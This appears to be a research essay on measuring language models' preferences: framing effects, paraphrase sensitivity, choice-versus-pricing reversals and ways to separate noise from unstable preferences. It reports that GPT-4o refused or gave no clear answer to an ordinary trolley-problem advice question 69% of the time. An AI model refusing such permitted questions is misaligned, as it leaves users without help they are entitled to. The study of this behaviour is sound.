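In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still give the listener different information. For example, someone who calls a glass half empty has probably seen it fuller. Two descriptions are *information equivalent* only if the listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. On this view, rationality requires a preference to stay the same only across information-equivalent descriptions.

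Suppose doctors describe a treatment by either its survival rate or its mortality rate, and choose the survival rate 70% of the time when the treatment works better than usual and 40% of the time when it works worse. A patient who initially thinks the two cases are equally likely should become 64% confident that the treatment is better if the doctor mentions survival, but only 33% confident if the doctor mentions mortality, even though either rate can be calculated from the other.

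People do choose their descriptions in this way. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment in which people rolled a die with black and white sides six times. When black came up three times, 83% of those whose die had only one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Listeners pick up on such habits. In another experiment, people poured water from a full cup into an empty one, then were asked to hand over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". They more often chose the cup that had started full when asked for a half-empty one.

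This reply works best for descriptions of a single quantity, such as a survival rate, and there is less evidence for it in the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie gave people full descriptions of both programmes, including deaths and lives saved, and asked them to describe the programmes to a committee. Among those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described that programme by the number of people saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the risky one. A description of the certain programme can therefore be a clue to what the speaker prefers. But people tended to describe the risky programme using both lives saved and deaths, which the original problem does not do. Sher and McKenzie say it is not yet known whether such clues are important in problems of this kind.

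A language model may make similar inferences, because its training text comes from people who had reasons for their choice of words. A researcher may assign frames at random without saying so in the prompt. If a model picks the library less often when the prompt mentions that the town would give up its planned pool, the model may have inferred that the town wanted the pool.

Psychologists have tested this explanation in people using two groups. The first group read about a basketball player's shots, described as either shots made or shots missed, and estimated the average for all players. Those who read about shots made guessed a lower average. The second group rated a player from a neutral description that included one of these estimates. They gave higher ratings when the estimate came from someone who had read about shots made, so the inference was enough to reproduce the framing effect.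 Researchers could run a similar test on a model by asking what it infers from each frame, then adding those inferences to a neutral prompt in a fresh conversation. If its choices change as they did with the original frames, the model may have a stable preference and be responding to information it infers from the wording.

### From new labels to new questions

Changes to a prompt range from superficial edits to rewrites that make it a different question. The table lists six changes to the library-or-pool question, roughly from least to most substantive.

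| Change | Example | What a stable preference predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing and labels | 1 and 2 instead of A and B | The same choice probability |
| Paraphrase | "Which would you rather see happen?" | The same choice probability, if the meaning really is the same |
| Gain or loss | "The town gives up its planned pool and opens a library" | The same choice, unless the description provides relevant information |
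| Request for advice | "Which one should I vote for?" | Possibly a different choice, because a model could prefer one option and recommend the other |
| Answer format | A paragraph instead of a letter | The same ranking, perhaps with more ties and refusals |
| Pricing instead of choosing | "What is the most the town should pay for each?" | A higher price for the option the model chooses |

These predictions are about choice probabilities or averages, not single answers. A change that only makes answers noisier moves each choice probability towards one half without crossing it. If the probability clearly crosses one half, extra noise can't be the only reason.

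Changing the answer format or asking for prices alters how researchers measure the preference, not how they describe the options. The principle that applies to these changes is *procedure invariance*, which says that different ways of measuring a preference should rank the options the same way.

### When a paraphrase asks something else

Paraphrasing a question can accidentally change its meaning. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 versions. They used all 50 to ask models about pairs of baby names, numbers and invented cities, presenting each pair in both orders.

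One version asked which item the model "would put first". Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name that comes first alphabetically, or the smaller number. Yet across all 50 versions, it picked the larger number 70% of the time. These answers don't conflict, just as a parent can prefer the name Zoe to Anna and still put Anna first in an alphabetical list.

The answers to this version were also unusually consistent. For each version, Blumer and colleagues looked for the ranking that fitted the most choices between numbers, then counted the choices that contradicted it. Only 0.2% of choices contradicted the ranking when the question was which number to put first, compared with a third when it was which number the model would "personally fancy". A coherent ranking is therefore not enough to show a preference. A researcher who picked the prompt with the most coherent answers might have measured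 the order of the numbers instead.

Other versions are borderline. In one, the models had to choose the item with "a greater intrinsic value", which for numbers could mean the larger one. Blumer and colleagues estimate that wording typically accounted for 1% to 20% of the variance in the models' answers, but their estimate includes such borderline versions.

Unusual results are not a reliable sign that a question has changed its meaning. "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" sometimes produced unusual answers too, although it clearly asks about preference. It would be safer for someone to judge whether the versions are equivalent before seeing any answers. Otherwise, a researcher could explain away any inconvenient result by saying that the rewording changed the question.

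### Asking for advice

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it towards one person instead. For *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) gave four OpenAI models four versions of a prompt about this dilemma and collected 100 answers to each version from each model. The original version named the dilemma without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time. When the question was instead whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes 99% of the time.

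Himmelreich attributes the low rate to safety refusals triggered by the request for advice. Given the original prompt, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time. Those responses would make the 14% yes rate a poor measure of its moral views, but they don't explain the whole gap. GPT-4o said no 17% of the time, so only about 45% of its clear answers were yes.

The request for advice doesn't fully explain the result either. Another version changed only the opening, describing the dilemma in full instead of just naming it, and GPT-4o said yes every time. Asking for advice seems to have mattered mainly when the prompt left out the details.

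The two questions also differ in meaning, because an act can be permissible without being advisable. In a related dilemma, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a person off a footbridge. GPT-4o-mini said yes 92% of the time when asked whether this was permissible, but only 7% of the time when the user asked whether to do it. A stable moral view could produce both figures. A tendency to say yes might also have contributed, since GPT-4o-mini said yes to the lever question even in a version that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the person in any of the four versions, although the same changes had greatly altered its answers about the lever.

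Himmelreich also found that the same prompt may get different results at a later date. The same version of GPT-4o had answered yes to the original lever prompt 30% of the time nine days earlier. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the earlier figure came from 1,000 answers. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed its safety filters, which operate separately from the model. Researchers who test one wording this week and another next week could mistake such a change for a prompt effect, so it's better to test the wordings together in a mixed order.

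### Free text and fixed answers

A small experiment with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared two answer formats. The models chose between pairs of tasks from a set of twelve. Ten were tasks that Claude Opus 4 had strongly liked or disliked in Anthropic's tests, such as designing a deep-sea creature or planning to sabotage nuclear power plants. The other two were doing nothing and doing anything the model liked. In one format, the models wrote freely and another model identified their choice. In the other, they had to name one of the options in a structured answer. The experimenter used five wordings and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each set of choices, fixing the rating for doing nothing at zero.

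Both formats put the same tasks above and below doing nothing, but the ratings differed in size, in some cases by more than their margins of error. The agreement is only weak evidence of stability, because half the tasks are harmless and most of the others are dangerous. The difference in size is also hard to interpret, because Bradley–Terry ratings measure value relative to noise. If writing freely made the choices less random, every rating would move away from zero without any change in preference. A change in the relative distances between tasks would be stronger evidence that the format mattered.

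In free text, both models often declined to choose between two tasks they rated low, which left less evidence about how those tasks compare. Refusing to pick either of two harmful tasks doesn't contradict picking one when forced to choose.

### Choosing one option and pricing the other higher

In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a large one, but asked for a higher price to sell the second gamble. This pattern, called a *preference reversal*, violates procedure invariance, because a person who prefers the first gamble should not accept less money for it than for the second.

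A similar experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 on 28 pairs of gambles. For each pair, the models chose between the gambles ten times and priced each one ten times, always in separate conversations. Let c be the share of choices that went to the safer gamble, and v the probability that a random price for the safer gamble is higher than a random price for the riskier one, with ties split evenly. A random choice then disagrees with a random pair of prices with probability

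c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

This rate averaged 48.4% at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at their highest. A model that chose and priced at random would have a rate of 50%, so the rate alone doesn't show a reversal.

The disagreements mostly went in one direction. The first term, c(1 − v), covers cases where the model chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher, and the second covers the opposite. At the lowest reasoning settings, the first term averaged 38.9% and the second 9.5%. Subtracting the second from the first gives c − v, so the models chose the safer gamble about 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher. At the highest settings, the terms were 25.4% and 5.3%, a gap of about 20 points. Sampling noise can't account for these gaps, because if the two procedures agreed apart from noise, c and v would be equal, and so would the two terms.

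The models rarely contradicted themselves on eight extra pairs where one gamble was better in every respect, so a general failure to understand the questions is unlikely. Choosing between gambles may draw attention to the odds, while pricing them in dollars may draw attention to the size of the prize. The models may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of the original experiments. Or they may have priced the gambles like sellers hoping for a good deal, adding a larger markup to gambles with large prizes. The markup would explain the mismatch without any change in preference.

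*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) compares two questions that both ask for a dollar amount. Six models read a description of what someone wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel room, and estimated that person's preferences, not their own. One question asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. The other showed two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive. The researchers asked each question 15 times.

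If the answers reflect one set of values, we can predict the second answer from the first. Suppose a model says that the person would pay up to $150 for a room that costs $100, and up to $270 for a room that costs $200. The rooms are worth $50 and $70 more than they cost, so the two offers would be equally attractive if the second room cost $20 more.

In 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model, the prediction missed by more than sampling noise would explain. If there were no real disagreement, about 5% would miss by that much by chance. The two questions produced clear preferences for opposite offers in only 2% to 13% of comparisons, so changing the question often altered the strength of the estimated preference but rarely reversed it.

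These results don't separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of wording, because Ford and colleagues used only one wording for each question. Even when the question stayed the same, comparing two offers directly sometimes gave a different answer from comparing each with an offer in between and adding up the results. This happened in 6% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the model, though clear reversals occurred in no more than 4%. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same however much the person spends, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget.

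### Goldin and Reck's consistent choosers

Suppose 40% of an internet company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Neither figure necessarily shows how many customers want to share their data. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use this example to introduce a method for recovering preferences from such choices. It needs four assumptions:

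- The frame doesn't change what anyone prefers.
- Which frame people see is unrelated to how they would choose, as when a researcher assigns frames at random.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

Under these assumptions, the 40% who share their data even when they have to opt in would also share it under the opt-out rule. Similarly, the 35% who refuse under the opt-out rule would refuse under either. The remaining 25% follow the default. The consistent choosers therefore make up 75% of customers, and the share of them who prefer to share their data is

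Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 53%

where Y₀ is the share who agree under the opt-in rule and Y₁ the share who agree under the opt-out rule. The company can calculate this without knowing which customers are consistent.

The method can't show what the other 25% prefer. The share of all customers who prefer sharing is 40% if everyone in this group would rather keep their data private, and 65% if no one in it would. Goldin and Reck warn against assuming that these customers resemble the rest, because people may be more consistent when they care more about the outcome. The range also depends heavily on the fourth assumption. If some customers deliberately go against the default, the share who prefer sharing could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

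The third assumption fails if a bias affects people under both frames. Goldin and Reck give the example of choosing between a payment now and a larger one later. An overly impatient person may take the early payment whichever option is the default, so the method would wrongly count the bias as a preference.

### Many pairs and one model

A study of one language model has no population of choosers, and its sampled answers should not be treated as separate people. Suppose a model picks the library 40% of the time under one frame and 65% under another. For one-token answers, each choice depends on a gap in scores plus a random disturbance, and the frame changes the gap. If the same disturbance occurred under both frames, the answer would stay the same whenever the disturbance was large enough to outweigh the change in the gap. The consistent answers would be those with the most extreme noise,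 so there is no reason to trust them more than the others.

Pairs of options are a better substitute for people. A researcher can ask about every pair under every frame, each in a fresh conversation, and see directly which choices stay the same. Goldin and Reck point out that such data would make the problem trivial for people too, except that seeing one frame may affect how a person answers the next. With a model, the researcher doesn't need to assign frames at random or assume that a frame pushes every choice in the same direction. She still has to assume that the frames don't change the preference and that consistent choices reveal it.

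She could then say that the model prefers A to B if it chooses A more than half the time under every frame, and leave the other pairs unranked. Goldin and Reck describe a similar proposal by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who draw conclusions only from a person's consistent choices. If the majority choices are transitive within each frame, the resulting partial ranking is transitive too, because a model that prefers A to B and B to C under every frame must also prefer A to C under each one. The ranking doesn't show whether the model's preferences on the unranked pairs are unstable or absent.

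Sampling noise can make pairs look consistent by chance. Suppose the model is exactly indifferent between two options, and the researcher collects eleven answers under each of two frames. The same option will win the majority under both frames half the time. If she requires at least nine of the eleven answers to favour the same option under both frames, only about 0.2% of such pairs will pass. The stricter rule will also leave more genuine but weak preferences unranked.

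The consistent pairs will mostly be those where the model strongly favours one option. The result therefore depends on how far apart the options are, as it does with correlations between rankings. Researchers should report the share of unranked pairs along with the ranking, preferably separately for close and distant pairs.

If every prompt in a study asked which number to "put first", nearly all the pairs would count as consistent, but the ranking would just be numerical order. Using more varied frames makes such a shared bias easier to detect, but it also raises the risk that some prompts present a different choice.

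## Which variation is error, and which is an unstable preference?

Sampling variance in a language model's answers might correspond to error in human choice, and prompt variance to unstable preferences. Or the variation caused by harmless rewording might be the closer match to error. It's also possible that we may be able to distinguish error from unstable preferences only by the pattern of the variation, not by its source.

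### Sampling noise as error

The best argument for treating sampling noise as error is that the question stays the same each time it is repeated. Social Science Space's *Daniel Kahneman on Noise* (2021) applies the same standard to a fingerprint analyst who sees only the print. If the analyst calls it a match one day and inconclusive another, that is noise. A change of mind caused by extra information about the case is a separate matter.

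Buchanan and Foster proved that drawing a single token acts like the noise in a fixed-utility model, whereas a new prompt changes the scores, as a change of taste would change what a person values. *Mind the Gap* relies on this reasoning to treat answers at temperature zero as a model's genuine leanings.

A random draw is not an error in the way a person's slip is. A person who presses the wrong button meant to press the other one, but if a model puts 70% on the library and 30% on the pool, and the software draws the pool, the software has followed the model's probabilities correctly. The researcher can also lower the supposed error rate by turning down the temperature, which leaves the model unchanged and has no equivalent for a person.

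### Rewording as error

A person is never in exactly the same state twice. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes doctors and judges who decide differently in the morning than in the afternoon, or on Monday than on Wednesday. The book calls this *occasion noise*, and Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the book attributes it to things like tiredness, bad moods and hurry.

Sibony and Sunstein say that algorithms are noise-free because the same inputs should give the same outputs. Apart from tiny numerical differences, this is true of a model's scores when it answers with one token in a fresh conversation. The model has no moods in such a conversation, so only changing the text can put it in a slightly different state. The nearest equivalent to a person answering after a bad night's sleep is therefore a model answering a question reworded in a way that shouldn't matter.

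A good deal of variation remains even without sampling. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. The acts violated seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and physical care, and came in six sets of decreasing severity. The researchers calculated choice probabilities from the models' token probabilities and showed every pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles, or the contradictions that prevented a ranking, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. For xAI's Grok model, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad in one set.

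This analogy also has weaknesses. People's moods arise from their lives, but a researcher writes the paraphrases, so the size of the "error" depends partly on which ones she chooses. Wording effects also recur in a way that moods don't. When Blumer and colleagues compared 50 wordings, those that favoured the first-listed baby name tended to favour the first-listed invented city too.

Sibony and Sunstein distinguish noise, which is scatter, from bias, which is a shared error in one direction. A wording effect biases a study that uses one prompt throughout, but adds noise to a study that draws a prompt at random for each question.

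### Looking at the pattern instead

Ford and colleagues write a model's numerical answer as a sum:

answer = value + persistent discrepancy + random draw

The value comes from whichever single set of values fits all the answers best. Repeating the question averages out the random draw but leaves the discrepancy untouched. For a choice between two options, the discrepancy can be split further:

score gap = value gap + frame effect + wording effect

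The frame effect is the effect that all wordings of a frame share, and the wording effect is what each wording adds to it. Wording effects behave like error if they differ from pair to pair and average out. A frame effect that recurs in a predictable direction behaves more like an unstable preference.

Prompt variance alone can't distinguish error from an unstable preference. Suppose two models choose between the library and the pool under a neutral frame and a loss frame, with four wordings of each frame. A positive score gap means the library scored higher than the pool.

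| Model and frame | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-driven, neutral | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Frame-driven, loss | −0.6 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.00 |
| Scattered, neutral | 1.2 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.15 |
| Scattered, loss | −1.1 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

For each model, the score gap has a variance of about 1.1 across the eight prompts. The frame-driven model favours the library under every neutral wording and the pool under every loss wording. The option the scattered model favours is as likely to change between wordings within a frame as between frames, and on average the model barely favours either one.

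#### Constructed preferences

The frame-driven model may not have had a preference before it was asked. Psychologists have long suspected this of people. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that people often construct their preferences while answering, because equivalent methods such as choosing and pricing can rank the same options differently. If the rankings differ, he asks, "how can preferences be defined and in what sense do they exist?" In their later edited book, *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people building preferences on the spot from available cues.

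"Instability" implies that one ranking replaced another, whereas a model can construct a preference without having an earlier ranking. We can't always distinguish the two from choices alone, because a frame that switches a model between two existing rankings could produce the same answers as a frame that gives it cues for constructing a new one.

Some evidence from models fits the idea that preferences are constructed. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured how models trade a sure outcome against a gamble. It closely examined realistic scenarios in which models tended to be cautious. Changing the prompt shifted the models' choices by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale when the bad outcome set off a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. The shifts were 0.15 to 0.24 when the bad outcome was just a lower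 quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that a stated consequence gives the model one clear rule to follow. Without a stated consequence, the model has to choose each time between maximising the quantity and being careful, and small changes to the prompt can affect that choice. They call this theory tentative, and it rests on three scenarios of each kind.

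### Hard cases

Near-indifference is hard to classify under any of the three views. If a model values the library and the pool equally, neither answer is an error, because the model has no preference for it to contradict. Nor is its preference unstable if a trivial wording effect tips the choice. The pattern of answers doesn't help to classify them, because answers to a near-tie scatter just as errors do. Human data present the same problem. Ford and colleagues point out that violations of transitivity concentrate among options of nearly equal value. Researchers therefore need to identify near-ties before they classify any other variation.

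A model may also randomise on purpose, like the models in Chawla and colleagues' study whose responses stated that they were picking at random. If sampling noise is error, about half of these answers are mistakes, even though the model chose as it said it would. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) notes that inconsistent choices can be a useful hedge for people who dislike unknown odds. A 50% rate under every wording could reflect either indifference or deliberate randomising. The model's written reasoning might help to distinguish them, if it reliably reflects how the model chose.

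If a model's answers to one prompt come from several rankings, repeated samples could include real changes of preference that look like errors. Wasson and colleagues tested two explanations on their 60 sets of choices, each covering one model, one severity level and one presentation order. A single ranking with errors in fewer than half the answers to each question fitted 36 sets, and a mixture of rankings without errors fitted 13, so at least 11 sets fitted neither.

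Random choices among seven principles would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts, so 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. But a position effect can produce a consistent ranking too. If researchers present every pair in the order of one fixed list, a model that always picks the first option will reproduce the list, and swapping every pair will reverse it. Grok's nearly complete reversal looks much like this. The models also answered without reasoning, so the test can't rule out that a model has several rankings that appear only when it writes out its arguments.

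Suppose a model picks the library 99% of the time, but only 1% of the time when the question has an extra comma. If prompt variance is instability, the comma has reversed the model's preference. Calling the change an error sounds more sensible, but the error is very large, a shift of 9.2 in the log-odds. If shifts of this size are common, the average over many wordings may barely predict how the model will answer the next one. Calling that average the model's preference and everything else error would then be misleading.

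Decisive answers are therefore weak evidence of a stable preference, because a model can be stable under one kind of change but not another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model to argue about moral questions using rewards that the model assigned itself. On highly ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs before training and 6.6% after. But the trained model was also 4.3 percentage points more likely to accept the framing of the user's question, according to a separate judge.

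A shift that repeats in one direction can still be an error. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports that many models' positions on ethical dilemmas changed when the question was reworded with a negation but kept the same content. It also notes that earlier work found models mishandling negation in comprehension tests. A model that misses the word "not" may contradict itself in the same direction every time, but this is most like a person misreading the question.

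Frames that add information cause the opposite problem, because a stable preference can produce a recurring shift. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) added cues to stories about moral conflicts, such as having the narrator condemn themselves or admit to a pattern of bad behaviour. These cues changed verdicts in fairly similar ways across models, while the effects of changing the point of view but preserving the content varied by model. A pattern of bad behaviour is a reason to blame the narrator more, so the recurring shift may show good judgment.

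Comparing plain rewrites with informative additions can help separate error from unstable preference. Mikaelson and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on 37 rewrites of a question about a gamble, all with the same information, and on 31 versions with an extra sentence, such as a note that a financial adviser would review the answer. They measured the *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that the model finds as attractive as the gamble. After they set aside the most variable fifth of each group, the certainty equivalent ranged over 0.86 tokens (an invented currency) for the rewrites and 0.91 for the additions. The extra sentences hardly widened the range, so there is little reason to think Opus was responding to what most of them meant.

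In these cases, looking at the pattern of variation works better than assigning each source to one category. But a recurring shift is evidence of an unstable preference only if it follows the frame's meaning and the frame adds nothing that should change the choice.

### Five tests

#### Does the variation shrink as the options differ more in value?

Errors should rarely reverse a strong preference. If wording effects on the score gap between two options follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, they will reverse the preference in 31% of wordings when the value gap is 0.5, 16% when it is 1, and about 2% when it is 2. But a frame that replaces the whole ranking can reverse strong preferences as easily as weak ones.

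The researcher has to measure the value gap between options separately from the reversals. If she uses the same answers for both, pairs that reverse often will look close in value just because they reverse. She could estimate the gaps from half of the wordings and count reversals in the other half. Finding fewer reversals at larger gaps still wouldn't prove that the variation is error, because a constant bonus for the first option would also cause fewer reversals as the gap grows.

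#### Does it average out over paraphrases?

If the standard deviation between wordings is 1, the average over 16 independent wordings will typically be off by 0.25, and more wordings will bring it closer to a settled value. If two frames have different averages, more paraphrases of each will make the difference clearer instead of removing it.

An average can also hide disagreement. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each pair's probabilities over all six severity levels and both orders, four of the five models gained a consistent ranking, and these rankings were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues call this result an artefact of averaging.

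That conclusion may be too strong. Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so several noisy measurements of one true ranking could all differ from it slightly. The agreement between models also suggests that the averages contain some real signal, though not necessarily about moral principles. Human raters judged the violations of physical care more severe than the violations of loyalty at every level, and the averaged rankings put physical care first and loyalty last, so the models may have been responding to severity rather than to the principles themselves.

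A better check is whether the average from half the prompts predicts the model's choices under the other half. If it does, the prompts share a ranking; otherwise, the average doesn't describe a preference the model would show in use.

Averages do seem to settle in some areas. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine open-weight models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. The most likely outcomes stabilised quickly under repeated sampling and remained stable when the temperature, wording and order changed. The choice of model affected the results more than the wording did.

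#### Does it repeat in the same direction?

Counting how many answers change doesn't show which way they change. Yang and colleagues code opposite edits as +1 and −1 and estimate the average shift towards one answer. They also measure the association between answers to two versions of each question, across many questions. This association is 1 if the answers always agree, near zero if the answers to the two versions are unrelated, and negative if the new version tends to reverse them.

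The direction of a change should also follow the frame's meaning. Blumer and colleagues found that differences between wordings were larger than sampling noise for all 21 tendencies they plotted. Commands seemed to favour the first-listed option more than other sentence types did. That effect is predictable, but it reflects a response to grammar and position rather than a preference for particular names or cities.

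In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), models rated their own welfare under prompts altered in ways that were not supposed to change their meaning. Three models gave much higher ratings under the altered prompts, whatever the alteration. A shift that doesn't depend on what was changed is better evidence of a measurement flaw than of a preference that depends on framing. A framing effect would be more convincing if it appeared under several wordings of the same frame and reversed when the frame was reversed.

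Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 also changed the welfare ratings significantly in that study, even with the same prompt. This may be because temperature 0 gives the most likely rating, while repeated sampling gives an average. The two can differ when the probabilities are lopsided.

#### Does it survive reasoning?

Variation that disappears when a model reasons step by step looks like error. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make almost completely rational choices when they reason this way. Without reasoning, they choose noisily and sometimes ignore probabilities.

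Reasoning might also replace a judgment with a calculation. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so a model that compares averages will give the same answer however the question is worded. Older OpenAI models came closer to comparing averages when the researchers asked them to reason, or made the comparison easier by showing them all the sure amounts together.

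Three of the four newest models barely varied at all. The standard deviation of the certainty equivalent between repeats was at most 0.034 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and changes to the prompt moved it by less than 0.2. The comparable figures for Claude Opus 5 were 0.312 between repeats and up to 1.459 between prompts. (The sure amounts rose in steps of one token, so the test could miss smaller changes in a model that switched sharply from the gamble to the sure amount.)

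GPT-5.6 Sol's steady answers to the small gamble came from a rule that didn't hold for larger sums. In a separate test with dollars, it was neutral towards risk when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the average to avoid the risk.

No formula can settle a choice between a library and a pool, so letting the model reason is a fairer test for that choice. If a frame effect persists when the model reasons, it is less likely to be a simple slip. If the effect disappears, the researcher should check whether the model considered the same question more carefully or switched to an easier one.

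#### Does the model correct it when it sees both answers?

People can say which of two conflicting answers they stand by. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* describes an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck in which people said whether their choices should follow a certain principle, and then chose between lotteries. When the experimenters pointed out conflicts, 47% of those with inconsistent answers treated the choice as a mistake and changed it to fit the principle, while 13% gave up the principle. About 40% apparently kept both answers, so the test didn't show which answer was wrong, if either.

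*Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) tried something similar with chatbots, but with judgments about cases described in different languages. The researchers told the models that their answers were inconsistent. Some models admitted the inconsistency and corrected it, but not in the same way in every conversation. Gemini sometimes stood by both answers and gave mixed justifications for why the two cases differed.

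A model's correction is informative only if it is consistent when repeated. Suppose a model picks the library under one wording and the pool under another, and is then asked in many new conversations to resolve the conflict. If it chooses the library nearly every time, the pool was probably an error. If it chooses each about half the time, the correction is as unstable as the original answers. If it keeps both answers and gives a relevant difference between the wordings, the preference may depend on context for a good reason.

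The test can also create the consistency it is meant to measure. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that showing models their earlier answer made them more confident in it and more likely to keep it. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. The models also gave too much weight to advice that opposed their first answer, so a prompt that presents the inconsistency as a criticism could make them abandon an answer too easily.

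In a fairer version, the researcher would start a new conversation, show the model both questions and both answers without saying who gave them, and ask which answer is better or whether both are acceptable. She should vary the order of the answers, repeat the test many times, and include pairs of answers that don't conflict to see whether the model "corrects" those too.

### Patterns and what they suggest

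No single test can distinguish error from an unstable preference, but some combinations of results favour one explanation of the variation over the others. The table lists near-ties and method effects first because they can look like most of the other patterns.

| Pattern | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Choice probability near one half under every wording, and a small improvement to either option settles the choice | Near-indifference |
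| Choice probability near one half even when one option improves, and the model says it is picking at random | Deliberate randomising |
| Answers shift towards one position, label or "yes", whatever the options are | Bias in the method of asking |
| Repeats differ, but the choice probability is the same under every wording | A steady leaning with sampling noise, whose size depends on the temperature |
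| Shifts differ from pair to pair, rarely reverse distant pairs, and average out to a ranking that predicts answers to new wordings | Error around a stable preference |
| Repeats with reasoning follow different arguments, each with its own consistent ranking | Several rankings behind one prompt |
| Shifts follow relevant information in the frame | A stable preference applied to new information |
| Shifts follow the meaning of a frame that adds no relevant information, recur across its paraphrases and survive reasoning | An unstable or constructed preference |
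| Large shifts with no clear direction, averages that fail to predict new answers, and corrections that go both ways | No settled preference |

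## How should models be compared with people and with one another?

People who face the same choice twice typically contradict themselves 20% to 30% of the time. A model's rate depends on the temperature, so there is no single figure to compare with the human one. With a score gap of 1 between the library and the pool, two answers to the same prompt disagree 39% of the time at a temperature of 1, 25% at about 0.57 and 1% at 0.2. An experimenter could therefore make this model look as inconsistent as a typical person, or far more consistent, by changing only the temperature.

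Answers to a repeated question also vary for different reasons in people and models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) borrows two terms from psychological testing. *Test-retest reliability* is agreement between repeats of the same question, and *parallel-forms reliability* is agreement between differently worded versions. Mood and tiredness lower test-retest reliability in people. In models, the causes are random sampling, rounding in computer arithmetic, and unannounced company updates.

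The disagreement rate also depends on how many answers are compared. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave models each multiple-choice question in six versions, the original and five paraphrases. On average, 15% to 30% of questions received more than one answer. Six answers have more chances to differ than two, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the human range, though the numbers are similar. When only one of the six answers differs, 5 of the 15 possible pairs disagree, so two versions chosen at random may have disagreed as little as 5% to 10% of the time.

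### A matched design

A fair comparison asks people and models the same questions, with the same changes, the same number of times. Suppose a researcher has 40 choices like the one between the library and the pool. Each person answers every choice twice, with other questions in between. The second time, ten choices are repeated exactly, ten are paraphrased, ten list the options in the opposite order, and ten use a new frame. Different people see different changes to the same choice. The model answers the same pairs of questions, each in a fresh conversation.

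Let p be the probability of picking the library under one version of a question, and q the probability under another. Two answers to the first version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers to the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One answer to each version disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two rates from the third leaves

extra disagreement = (p − q)²

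The extra disagreement, after subtracting the noise between repeats, is the square of the change in choice probability. To calculate it, the researcher needs to show some people the new version twice, since they may answer it more or less consistently than the original. The formula also assumes that the two answers are independent, but people remember some of their earlier answers, so they will look somewhat more consistent than they would without memory.

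Here are some invented results, assuming that exact repeats disagree equally often for every version. The typical shift is the square root of the extra disagreement.

| Second presentation | People: disagreement | People: typical shift | Model: disagreement | Model: typical shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 25% | – | 10% | – |
| Paraphrase | 28% | 17 points | 18% | 28 points |
| Swapped order | 29% | 20 points | 30% | 45 points |
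| New frame | 40% | 39 points | 35% | 50 points |

After a paraphrase, the model contradicts itself less often than people do, 18% of the time compared with 28%. But people would have contradicted themselves 25% of the time even without the paraphrase, and the paraphrase changes the model's choice probability more than it changes theirs.

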